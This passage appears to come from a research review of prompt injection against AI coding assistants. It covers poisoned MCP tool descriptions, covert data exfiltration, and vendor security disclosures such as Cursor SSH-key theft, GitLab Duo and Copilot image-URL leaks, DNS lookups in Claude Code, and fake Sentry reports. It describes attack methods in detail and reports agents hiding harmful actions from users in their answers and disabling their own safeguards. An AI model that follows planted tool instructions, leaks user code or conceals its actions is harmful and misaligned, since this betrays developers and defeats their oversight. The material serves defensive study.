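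They also tested a real product, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 100 trials offered the assistant 20 tools, including a malicious one that targeted the conversation history. Claude Code selected the malicious tool in 22 trials, with an average score of 0.77. With only 100 trials, the underlying selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The observed 22% is well below the 89% in the main experiment, but the model, the client and the number of competing tools had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. In the main experiments, too, the attack became less effective as the number of non-malicious tools grew.

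A rate of 22% is still high for a tool that stays installed. If every session had the same independent risk, a developer would have a 92% chance of at least one leak in ten sessions. Real sessions are not independent, and a developer whose work never suits the tool might never leak anything. Sonnet 5 has since replaced Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the newer model resists prompt injection better, but nobody has published a repeat of this test on it.

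### Tests on newer models

AI companies also test their own models for prompt injection, and their recent tests show much lower attack success rates than the academic studies. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. These were adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's defences, with 200 attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

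OpenAI's figures from August 2026 are similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three GPT-5.6 models when the instructions were in material the model processed, which can include code repositories and tool responses. When the attacker addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly as the user, the rate was about 0.05%. A comparable figure for Google comes from LivePI, an outside benchmark. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a May 2026 leaderboard, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 10.7%.

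All three companies have released newer models since these tests. The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts, and only some had safeguards active outside the model. Those safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, shows that browser attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41% of the time without safeguards and 7.43% with them.

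These results are only indirect evidence about poisoned tool descriptions, because they mostly concern instructions in web pages, files and tool results, and an attack that works in one place may fail in another. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants commands in tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for MCPTox. Similarly, a model that resists one kind of text may not resist another.

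The same experiment weakens the idea that tool descriptions get special authority from often appearing next to the product maker's instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result is more prominent to the model because it comes at the end of the context, while a description is one of many near the beginning. Xie and colleagues also found that their attacks worked much better when they used the tool's results as well as its description.

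Injection tests typically plant a command that conflicts with what the user wants, and companies can train models to ignore such commands. The ContextLeak descriptions instead read like ordinary documentation, and nearly all of them passed the detectors that Jia and colleagues tried. A model trained to ignore commands in web pages may still give a tool the whole conversation without checking whether the tool needs it.

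Because anyone can install Claude Code or Cursor, an attacker can also test many tool descriptions in private and publish only the one that works best. The success rate after many attempts is therefore more informative than the rate for one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

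In 2026, Xie and colleagues added newer assistants and models to their study, but tested them only for whether an attacker could make the assistant run a command. Descriptions adapted from MCPTox failed in every attempt on all five assistants in this round. They also failed on older models such as Sonnet 4 and Grok-4, so the result does not show that newer models have improved. Running an unknown command is also more conspicuous than adding text to a search query. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was among the combinations with no successful attacks in up to ten attempts. If the true success rate were 22%, as in the ContextLeak trial, ten failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time.

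The move to deferred loading of tool descriptions in Cursor and Claude Code gives clearer evidence. With Sonnet 4.5, the attack that used both descriptions and results succeeded in every attempt on an older version of Cursor, but in only 20% of attempts on the new version. In Claude Code with the same model, the rate fell from 70% to zero. It stayed at 100% in Cline, which had made no such change. Other differences between the versions may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that keeping descriptions away from the model makes the attack much less likely to succeed. Some danger remains because the model still has to read the description of any tool it seriously considers using.

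### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both conclude that more capable models tend to be more susceptible. Their reasoning is that a model which is better at following instructions is also better at following malicious ones. The best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models in MCPTox, because the researchers could turn reasoning on and off without changing anything else. With reasoning on, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The attack success rates were:

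| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in every model. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from their calculations, so broken tool calls alone do not explain the lower rates without reasoning.

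Size had no such consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the 8-billion-parameter one. The largest model, which uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, was less susceptible than the 32-billion-parameter one. Comparisons between companies also showed no consistent pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) was far less susceptible than GPT-4o-mini (61.8%), a smaller and weaker model.

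The ContextLeak results also give mixed support to the claim that more capable models are easier to exploit. GPT-5-mini selected the malicious tool more often than the more capable GPT-5.1 when the attack targeted the user's request (81% against 71%), but GPT-5.1 selected it more often when the attack targeted the list of tools. The claim is more convincing for weaker models, because a model that uses tools badly is also hard to exploit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, chose the correct tool for only 18% of benign tasks and selected the malicious one in 43% of attacks on the user's request, compared with 58% and 82% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

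However, training can make a model much less likely to choose a malicious tool with only a small loss in its ability to choose honest ones. Jia and colleagues tested versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Training with StruQ and SecAlign cut the model's selection of the malicious tool from 43% of attacks to 8% and 10%, respectively. Its choice of the correct tool on honest tasks fell much less, from 18% to 15% and 17%. That small loss can hardly explain why the model so rarely chose the malicious tool, although Jia and colleagues attribute the added safety mainly to weaker tool use, and the quality of the arguments the model passed to tools did decline. A third method, Meta-SecAlign, preserved more of the model's ability but gave almost no protection.

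The newer tests by Xie and colleagues allow a comparison between generations of model in the same version of Cline. The table gives the success rates of the attack that used both descriptions and tool results, in up to ten attempts per model:

| Company | Older model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 30% | GPT-5.5 | 20% |
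| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% |
| xAI | Grok-4 | 100% | Grok-4.20 | 100% |

Each company's newer model is more capable than its older one, but none was more susceptible, and only Anthropic's was much less susceptible. How a company trained its model evidently mattered more than how capable the model was.

Anthropic's own results are similar. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that when models used extended reasoning while operating a computer, single attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 17.8% against the larger Opus 4.6, and 0.43% against Mythos Preview, which is more capable than either. Without extended reasoning, the rates for Sonnet and Opus were slightly higher, at 14.4% and 20.0%, the opposite of the pattern in Qwen3. Progress has not been steady, though, as Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos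 Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use.

The claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. More capable models are better able to carry out malicious instructions, which can make attacks more successful when the models lack suitable training. Training against planted commands can outweigh that effect. The companies' tests do not isolate descriptions that contain no obvious command, so it is unclear whether the training also protects against them.

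### Pasted source code

None of these experiments measured the theft of pasted source code. ContextLeak's main results concern everyday requests, and its trial on Claude Code targeted invented conversation histories. ToolLeak used coding assistants but extracted their makers' system prompts. MCPTox and MCP Pitfall Lab mainly tested whether models would misuse other tools.

Together, the studies make the theft of the discount function plausible. ToolLeak shows that coding assistants will put long passages of hidden text into a tool call's arguments, and ContextLeak shows that models will give a user's own words to a tool that the task did not require. The success rate of such a theft could still differ greatly from the published figures. It could be higher because models constantly handle code in tool calls and may treat another copy as routine, or lower because a coding assistant has built-in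 tools for most of its work and may seldom need an outside one.

The leak might also interrupt the user's work. In most ContextLeak runs, the malicious tool was the first and only tool that the model called. A developer who asked for unit tests and received none would probably investigate, so a covert theft also requires the model to finish the user's task. Another study, Log-To-Leak, examined this requirement.

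A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could place a unique, harmless string in a function, paste the function into current assistants with default settings and a malicious tool installed, and give them ordinary coding tasks. They would then count how often the string reached the tool. This would also catch a model that sent only the line with the password, which an edit-distance score would record as almost no leak.

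## Experiments on whether the assistant's visible work stays normal

Researchers call these thefts "covert" or "silent", which can mean three things. The assistant's answer may be normal, as when a developer who asked for unit tests gets working tests and no mention of any other action. The record of tool calls may be normal, containing only calls consistent with the request. Or the developer may not notice anything, which depends on where they look.

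If the assistant steals code by making an extra call to the attacker's tool, its answer still looks normal, but the trace shows the extra call. Even the list of calls looks normal if the assistant instead hides the code in a query that the developer wanted.

Experimenters have mostly measured the model's answer or whether it finished the task, which is not quite the same as measuring whether its visible work stayed normal. None of the attack experiments below observed a developer at work.

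### One extra call after the work is done

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, tested an attack that leaves the user's task alone and adds a single call at the end. They write a normal run as

*A*(*q*) = ⟨*t*⁽¹⁾, *t*⁽²⁾, …, *t*⁽ᵏ⁾, *r*⟩

where *q* is the user's request, *t*⁽¹⁾ to *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ are the legitimate tool calls in order, and *r* is the answer. A successful attack produces

*A*ᵢₙⱼₑ꜀ₜ(*q*) = ⟨*t*⁽¹⁾, *t*⁽²⁾, …, *t*⁽ᵏ⁾, *t*_log, *r*⟩

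where *t*_log is a call to a logging tool that the attacker runs. The attacker wants four things in its arguments: the user's request, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response, and the answer the model is about to give. If the developer had pasted the discount function into the request, the attacker would receive the function and probably the tests as well.

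The third item extends the theft beyond pasted code. If the assistant has just fetched a file from a private GitHub repository, it can copy that file into a call to the attacker's server, despite the protocol's rule that servers should not have access to one another's data.

The attack requires the usual conditions for a leak through a tool's arguments. The user must also have enabled the attacker's server alongside the one needed for the task.

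Hu and colleagues used several measures, including an attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the logging call came directly before the answer. This rate may understate the leakage, because a logging call made earlier in the run counts as a failed attack even though it has already sent the data out.

They calculated payload accuracy only for successful runs. It is the average share of the four items that the model filled in correctly. The request and the server's name had to match exactly, but the server's response and the answer only had to score above 0.75 on a measure of shared vocabulary that gives rare words more weight. Like ContextLeak's edit-distance score, payload accuracy is a poor measure of how much harm a leak would do.

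Finally, they compared how many tasks the model completed, and how many tokens it used, with and without the malicious description.

The experiment tested four models with five MCP servers: GitHub, the mapping service Mapbox, PayPal, a source of market data, and a browser controller. The 555 requests ranged from finding code in a repository to creating an invoice. The researchers tried five versions of the malicious description and averaged the results. GPT-5 could not produce valid calls for the market-data and browser servers, which left 18 usable model-server pairs.

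The attack succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair, and in at least 80% of runs in 15 of the 18. Payload accuracy ranged from 76.55% to 95.64%. The GitHub results are the closest to a coding assistant's normal work:

| Model | Attack success | Payload accuracy | Tasks completed, without → with attack | Tokens used, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.64% | 94.80% | 74.9% → 74.9% | 23,900 → 32,100 |
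| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.51% | 85.96% | 71.9% → 78.5% | 49,500 → 76,000 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 93.51% | 72.1% → 50.6% | 27,600 → 24,700 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.89% | 94.14% | 63.5% → 62.5% | 22,600 → 30,700 |

GPT-5's 100% result is surprising because the model often leaked nothing in the ToolLeak experiment. The difference may be because this attack targeted the user's material rather than system prompts, but the two attacks also differed in other ways.

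An attacker would not need much skill, because descriptions that GPT-4o wrote without the researchers' method succeeded in 38.40% to 100% of runs across the same pairs. Three defences the researchers tried with GPT-4o on GitHub left the success rate above 55%.

All four models are now old, and the researchers ran them in their own test program, not in a product. They also checked two products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each connected to GitHub. In both, the assistant finished the legitimate GitHub calls and then called the logging tool. This confirms that the attack can work in real products, but the researchers checked only one configuration of each and gave no success rate, so the checks don't show how often it works.

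### Whether the model still finishes the task

Task completion changed by no more than 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18 pairs. This figure overstates the disruption, because the 6.63-point change was an improvement, by Claude Sonnet 4 on GitHub. The largest fall among the 16 was 2.38 points.

Six of those 16 pairs are weak evidence, though. On the market-data and browser servers, the models completed only 11% to 22% of tasks even without an attack, so there was little for an attack to disrupt. The other ten pairs are stronger evidence, because the models completed between 57% and 94% of tasks without an attack. Even so, an average could stay unchanged if some tasks newly failed while others newly succeeded.

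GPT-5 was the exception, with its completion rate falling by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on Mapbox (from 51.0% to 32.6%). It also used fewer tokens on both servers, which suggests that it sometimes dropped part of the user's job and made the logging call early. With the simpler descriptions written by GPT-4o, the drops were larger, at 34.5 points on GitHub and 31.6 on Mapbox. GPT-5 followed the malicious description most reliably, and its work also suffered most, so its users would have had the best chance of noticing that something was wrong.

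Other attacks do more damage to the user's task. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested five attacks that planted instructions in tool results, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary requests with planted tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Task completion fell in all 19 combinations of model and attack, by 0.2 to 54.6 percentage points, and tended to fall further under attacks that succeeded more often.

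Timing is one likely reason for the difference. The model makes the logging call after finishing the legitimate calls, so there is less work left to disrupt. An instruction that arrives in the middle of a job can divert the model before it has what it needs.

### Whether the answer mentions the extra action

A model can complete the user's task perfectly and still write, above the tests, that it also logged the conversation. Hu and colleagues did not check for this, and they acknowledge that their measures of completed work do not show that a user would overlook the extra call.

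Lee and colleagues checked it directly. They split the attack success rate into two parts:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is covert if the final answer contains no sign of the planted action and overt if the answer reveals it. In one overt run, a user asked for their total spending in March, and Llama-3.3-70B changed their password, said so, and then gave the total. In a covert run with the same request, Qwen3-235B sent a payment to the attacker's account and reported only the total.

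GPT-4o judged which answers were covert. To check its judgement, two people labelled 500 successful attacks, 100 from each of the five types. They classed 201 as covert, and GPT-4o classed 198. The covert share ranged from 13% for one type of attack to 73% for another. The 40% average doesn't generalise, because the sample contained equal numbers of each type, but the results do show that a successful injection can't be assumed to be covert.

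The researchers also ran three of the attacks on 544 data-theft cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, using Llama-3.3-70B. The attack that succeeded most often was also the least covert, as the model's answer revealed all 250 thefts. The other two succeeded 213 and 200 times and stayed hidden in 161 and 108 of those runs, respectively.

The agent's last step strongly affected whether a run was overt or covert. Among 2,087 successful runs, 71% of the overt ones ended with the planted action, while in 68% of the covert ones the agent returned to the user's task before answering. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the final answer tends to describe the most recent step.

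If that holds for poisoned tool descriptions, it is a problem for the logging attack, whose extra call is by definition the last step before the answer. Putting the call last protects the user's task, but it may also make the model more likely to mention the call. However, a logging call may look too routine to mention, and nobody has published a count of how often final answers mention it. Such a count would be easy to get, because Hu and colleagues' test program records each run and someone could read through the final answers.

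*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them newer than those in the two previous studies. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and then gave an answer that concealed it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

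Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest rate of the three settings, at 2.51%. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so each attempt would usually be harder for a real attacker. The organisers had also asked for any filters outside the models to be off.

The models also differed in how often they concealed successful attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer passed the concealment check and any other tests 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude, the more resistant of the two, was thus also more likely to leave a clue when an attack succeeded. Amazon's models did not follow this pattern. Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier but concealed successful ones slightly more often (38% against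 33%).

### Data that leaves while the answer looks harmless

Lan and colleagues measured both the agent's answer and the data leaving the machine. They put a secret in the agent's context and gave it the same request every time, to summarise a web page. The page's preview text or contents included an instruction to send the secret to an address the researchers controlled, and they recorded what arrived there.

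The agent sent a request to that address in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). The researchers report that the final answer was benign in 95% of those runs, or about 402. They do not explain how they decided this, which matters because a summary that mentions a "connectivity check" might look harmless to one reader and suspicious to another. Lee and colleagues had people label a sample of answers for this reason.

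The test also favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues say. It used a single small model, with 7 billion parameters and almost no system prompt, and the secret was in plain view. The instructions came from web pages, not tool descriptions. The result shows that an agent can leak data and still return a harmless-looking summary, but the 88.1% and 95% figures are poor guides to what a current coding assistant with a poisoned tool would do.

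In half the runs, the instructions told the agent to divide the secret among several requests. The agent contacted the attacker's address in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent everything at once. The paper's figures for how much leaked in the divided transfers contain an error. It defines Leak@*k* as

Leak@*k* = (runs in which any of the first *k* requests contains sensitive data) / (all runs)

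The paper reports 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first one and any run that counts towards Leak@1 must also count towards Leak@3. The results for the individual configurations average 26.3%, so the mistake is probably in the Leak@3 figure or in how the researchers calculated it.

The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which every part of the secret arrived, but gives no result for it, so it is unclear how often the attacker could have reassembled the whole secret. The count of 423 runs with outbound requests does not depend on either measure.

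### Whether a developer would notice

Surveys suggest that many developers would not look closely at an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Such a developer might read every line of the new tests but approve the call that copied the discount function without checking it. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not.

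In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Most judged an agent by what they could see and review, such as its output and its changes to files, and understood much less clearly what it did with their data. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's proper role went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

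Yan's experiment comes closest to testing users directly, but it involved an agent overstepping its role rather than a tool stealing code. The two surveys rely on what people say they do, and neither used a representative sample. Developers might spot an unfamiliar logging tool more readily than these results suggest, particularly in a client that displays each tool call. A fair test would have to give developers ordinary work and a poisoned tool without telling them that the study was about security.

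### Side effects that could give a theft away

The most direct sign is a tool call that the developer's task does not need. In Hu and colleagues' attack, every successful run includes such a call immediately before the answer. If the developer asked only for unit tests, the trace might show the assistant reading a file, looking up the testing library and running the tests. A further call to some other tool, with the discount function in its arguments, would stand out to anyone who opened the trace. Some companies' own logging tools produce much the same pattern, so the defender also needs to know who operates the tool. The sign disappears if the model puts the function into a call that the developer wanted.

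Token use is easier to monitor but harder to interpret. It rose in 13 of the 18 pairs, most of all for Claude Sonnet 4 on the market-data server, where the average went from 51,100 to 95,300 tokens. The copied text probably accounts for little of this, because a 600-character function is only about 200 tokens, whereas an extra call adds a round in which the model reads the whole conversation. The increase therefore reflects the extra round rather than the amount of code stolen, and there would be almost no increase if the code were stolen during a call the user wanted.

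Token use fell in the other five pairs, including all three usable GPT-5 pairs. A developer also has no clean run of the same task to compare with, and the published averages do not show how much token use varies between clean runs. A company could compare token use on similar tasks before and after installing a server. Claude Sonnet 4's use rose by about half on both GitHub and Mapbox, which should be visible across many sessions. But a harmless new server also adds descriptions and calls, so such a rise is only a reason to inspect the traces.

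A failed task is even weaker evidence of an attack. GPT-5 failed 27.9% of its GitHub tasks without an attack and 49.4% with one, so a failure is about 1.8 times as likely under attack. If the chance that a developer has a malicious tool active is one in a thousand, one failed task raises it to roughly 1.8 in a thousand. For most of the other pairs, failures were almost equally common with and without the attack, so a failure would give the developer almost no evidence either way.

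In Lee and colleagues' sample, 299 of 500 successful attacks left some sign in the assistant's answer, such as an unfamiliar address or a remark about a step the user had not requested. Developers could easily overlook such a remark because they are used to assistants doing a little more than they were asked. The answer is worth checking against the trace before the session is closed.

Network traffic is another sign of an attack. Lan and colleagues ran their agent 120 times on clean pages, and it never contacted the attacker's address. They take this as evidence that outbound requests are a reliable signal, but a clean page gives an agent no reason to contact that address. A defender does not know the address in advance, so they have to look for any unfamiliar destination, and coding assistants regularly contact new ones to fetch documentation and install packages. The control runs could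 not measure how many false alarms this would cause in ordinary development work.

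## Demonstrations by security researchers on released products

Most of the experiments described so far ran models inside the researchers' own test programs. Security researchers have also attacked released products, with the vendor's interface, permissions and safeguards in place. Each demonstration shows that an attack was possible in one version of one product, but not how often the attack works, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection against such attacks.

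### Cursor: a private key in a tool call

In April 2025, Invariant Labs gave Cursor a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool also had a text field, and the tool's description contained instructions for the model to fill this field with the contents of private files. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read its own MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key, then sent both to the malicious server in the tool call.

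Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than a simplified tool name, and even its expanded view left out the private key. A user who confirmed the call would have thought they were approving a sum. In its answer, the model explained how addition works. The trace was much better evidence, because it showed the assistant opening the key, which it had no reason to do to add two numbers.

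Invariant Labs then demonstrated the shadowing attack in Cursor by connecting it to two servers, one with a trusted email tool and one with the malicious adding tool. The adding tool's description caused Cursor to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never ran, and the changed recipient appeared in the interaction log only in the arguments of the email call. If the user had asked Cursor to email the discount function to a colleague, the attacker would have received it instead.

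The notification mentions no response or fix from Cursor. Cursor still displayed arguments poorly seven months later, when Huang and colleagues compared clients. Cursor's later move to deferred loading probably makes the attack less likely to succeed, but does not help a user shown an incomplete dialog.

Invariant Labs recommended that clients display full tool descriptions, control the flow of data between servers, and pin each server and its tools to a version that the user has checked. Pinning protects users only if the client checks the pinned version correctly. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a code repository replace a pinned plugin with malicious code.

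### GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat: source code in image requests

GitLab Duo is the assistant built into GitLab, a platform where teams store and review code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes an attack that didn't require anyone to install a tool. The researchers hid instructions in a file in a public project. When another user asked Duo an ordinary question about that file, Duo followed the instructions, read code changes from one of the user's private projects, and put them in the address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the researchers' server.

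Duo could read the private project because it had the permissions of the user who asked the question. The user did not have to click a link or approve a tool call. Legit Security says the same method could have exposed confidential reports of security flaws, which teams often keep in the same system as their code.

GitLab filtered Duo's answers with DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous code from web content. DOMPurify allows images by default because its main purpose is to stop an outsider's scripts from running on the page. Duo also displayed its answers piece by piece as they arrived, so the browser could load an image before it was clear whether the image was part of a code sample.

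Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025 and published its account on 22 May, after GitLab had fixed it. Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to addresses outside gitlab.com. GitLab told the researchers that it had also dealt with the prompt injection, but the patch they describe only closes the route by which code could be sent out. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that the display bug was gone but the risk remained.

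GitHub's Copilot Chat had a similar weakness, although GitHub's defences were stronger. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in June 2025 a researcher placed instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Copilot followed them whenever another user asked about the pull request, and it could read that user's private repositories.

GitHub's pages load images only from domains that GitHub owns. Outside images reach users through a GitHub service called Camo, which fetches only addresses that GitHub has signed. This should prevent an attacker from inventing an address that contains stolen text, but the researcher found a way to send text out through addresses with valid signatures. In the demonstrations, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. It also searched a user's code for Amazon cloud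 keys and sent out the result. The images were single transparent pixels, so the user saw nothing unusual.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub reported that it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, dates the public account to 8 October. The monitor classes the case as an incident because it led to "a security breach risk and potential harm to users". However, Legit Security describes only its own tests and reports no victims, so counting entries in such a database would overstate the number of thefts.

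Both attacks used a route that was already well known. In June 2024, Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such cases, discussed the same weakness in Copilot Chat for the VS Code editor. His *GitHub Copilot Chat* also lists earlier cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. Willison argues that any chat interface is vulnerable if it combines private data, untrusted text and automatically loaded images. GitHub responded by blocking images from untrusted domains in VS Code.

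CamoLeak shows that a list of trusted domains protects the user only if none of those domains forwards requests to someone else, which is what Camo is designed to do. GitLab's fix makes the same assumption about addresses under gitlab.com. Turning images off is less convenient for users but does not rely on that assumption.

In all these cases, the instructions came from project content rather than a tool's description. But the route by which data left did not depend on the source of the instructions, so if an assistant with this weakness also accepted third-party tools, an attacker could have used the same route through a malicious tool description.

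### Claude Code: name lookups without approval

Claude Code normally asks the user for approval before it runs a command, but it skips this step for a list of commands treated as safe. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that the list included programs that look up domain names, which an attacker could use to steal data. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the owner can receive stolen text placed in the name. Instructions planted in material that Claude Code was reading could therefore make it open a file and send out the contents without asking the user.

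Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, in version 1.0.4 by correcting the list. Companies that monitor only web traffic could miss such an attack, because web proxies do not normally handle name lookups. The evidence would have been in the assistant's record of commands and in the logs of the company's name servers.

### MCP sampling: output that the user does not see

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a popular coding assistant that it chose not to name. The test focused on sampling, in which an MCP server requests text from the client's model. The researchers built a server with a tool that summarised code. When a user asked for a summary, the tool sent the model the code, a request to summarise it, and hidden instructions.

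In one test, hidden instructions told the model to add a fictional story after its summary. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense, and the server received them. The user saw only a normal summary because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The full text was available in the server's console, which few users would open. Unit 42 stresses that this depended on how one client displayed its results and that other clients may show the full output.

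In another test, the model's reply to the server contained an instruction that became part of the conversation. The assistant then answered the user's next question in the style of a pirate, even though the user had told it not to use any tools. A malicious server could influence later work in the same way, on code it had never received. The researchers also got the assistant to write a file to the user's disk. The assistant mentioned the new file in the middle of the summary, where a user could easily miss it.

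None of these tests sent a user's code to an outsider who did not already have it, since a tool that summarises code has to receive it anyway. The tests are better evidence about what users can see. The hidden story shows that a client can make a suspicious output look like a normal answer by shortening it, without any deception by the model.

Unit 42 does not report a response from the vendor, but the protocol has since deprecated sampling.

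### Sentry: malicious text from an honest tool

Attackers can sometimes use an existing tool instead of writing their own. Sentry collects error reports from running software. Its customers put a public key in their web pages so that users' browsers can submit reports, and Sentry's documentation describes publishing the key as safe because the key only allows submitting reports. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the security firm Tenet used such keys to submit fake reports containing instructions. When a developer asked an assistant to fix outstanding errors, the assistant fetched the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command in it.

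The developer would see the assistant working on an error, as requested. The command ran with the developer's full privileges, so it could have read any file the developer could read and sent it anywhere. Tenet warned that an attacker could steal private code and the credentials for the systems that build and release software. Tenet demonstrated that its own test command ran. Theft would have taken little more, but Tenet did not demonstrate it.

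Muncaster reports that Tenet Security's attack succeeded 85% of the time across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but does not give the number of attempts. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on fake errors in controlled testing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead refers to assistants at more than 100 companies, which is a stronger claim.

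Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a public key that accepts reports. That figure mostly measures how many organisations use Sentry in the way its documentation recommends. An attack would also require a developer to ask a coding assistant connected to Sentry to fix errors.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. According to SC Media, a broader fix is difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands. The agents in Tenet's tests ran the command even after the researchers told them to ignore untrusted data. A company that carefully reviewed the Sentry tool and found nothing wrong with its author or description could still be vulnerable to this attack.

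### Instruction files and built-in browsers

Coding assistants also read instruction files, in which developers describe how the assistant should work on a project. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. Forever Security had noticed a coding agent trying to install a known malicious package and traced the instruction to that file. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a web page can save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything.

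The researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. On Codex, they used the attacker's own file inside an isolated virtual machine, and the agent fetched and ran the malicious package. The file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token. An attacker with that token could take over the user's account with the assistant's provider, and that account may hold earlier conversations about code.

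The attack requires the user to start the agent in the folder that contains the file, such as Downloads. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads. Elsewhere, the same post gives half as the share of companies whose employees run these assistants at all, which would be much less worrying. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, so its post is also advertising, and that nobody has independently checked the numbers.

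Several coding tools now include a web browser, which gives malicious pages another way to attack them. In November, *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could steal credentials, reach local files, and get agents to turn off their own safeguards. Turning off a safeguard undermines any defence that relies on the client's settings, including the approval of individual tool calls.

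### Product flaw or misplaced trust

Vendors have readily accepted responsibility when the client did something the user had not requested, such as loading an image or running a command without asking. GitLab also acknowledged the prompt injection itself as a security issue. Microsoft treats unsafe default settings similarly. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists CVE-2026-50519, a flaw from June 2026 in which an insecure default could disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated it important, issued a fix, and recorded no exploitation.

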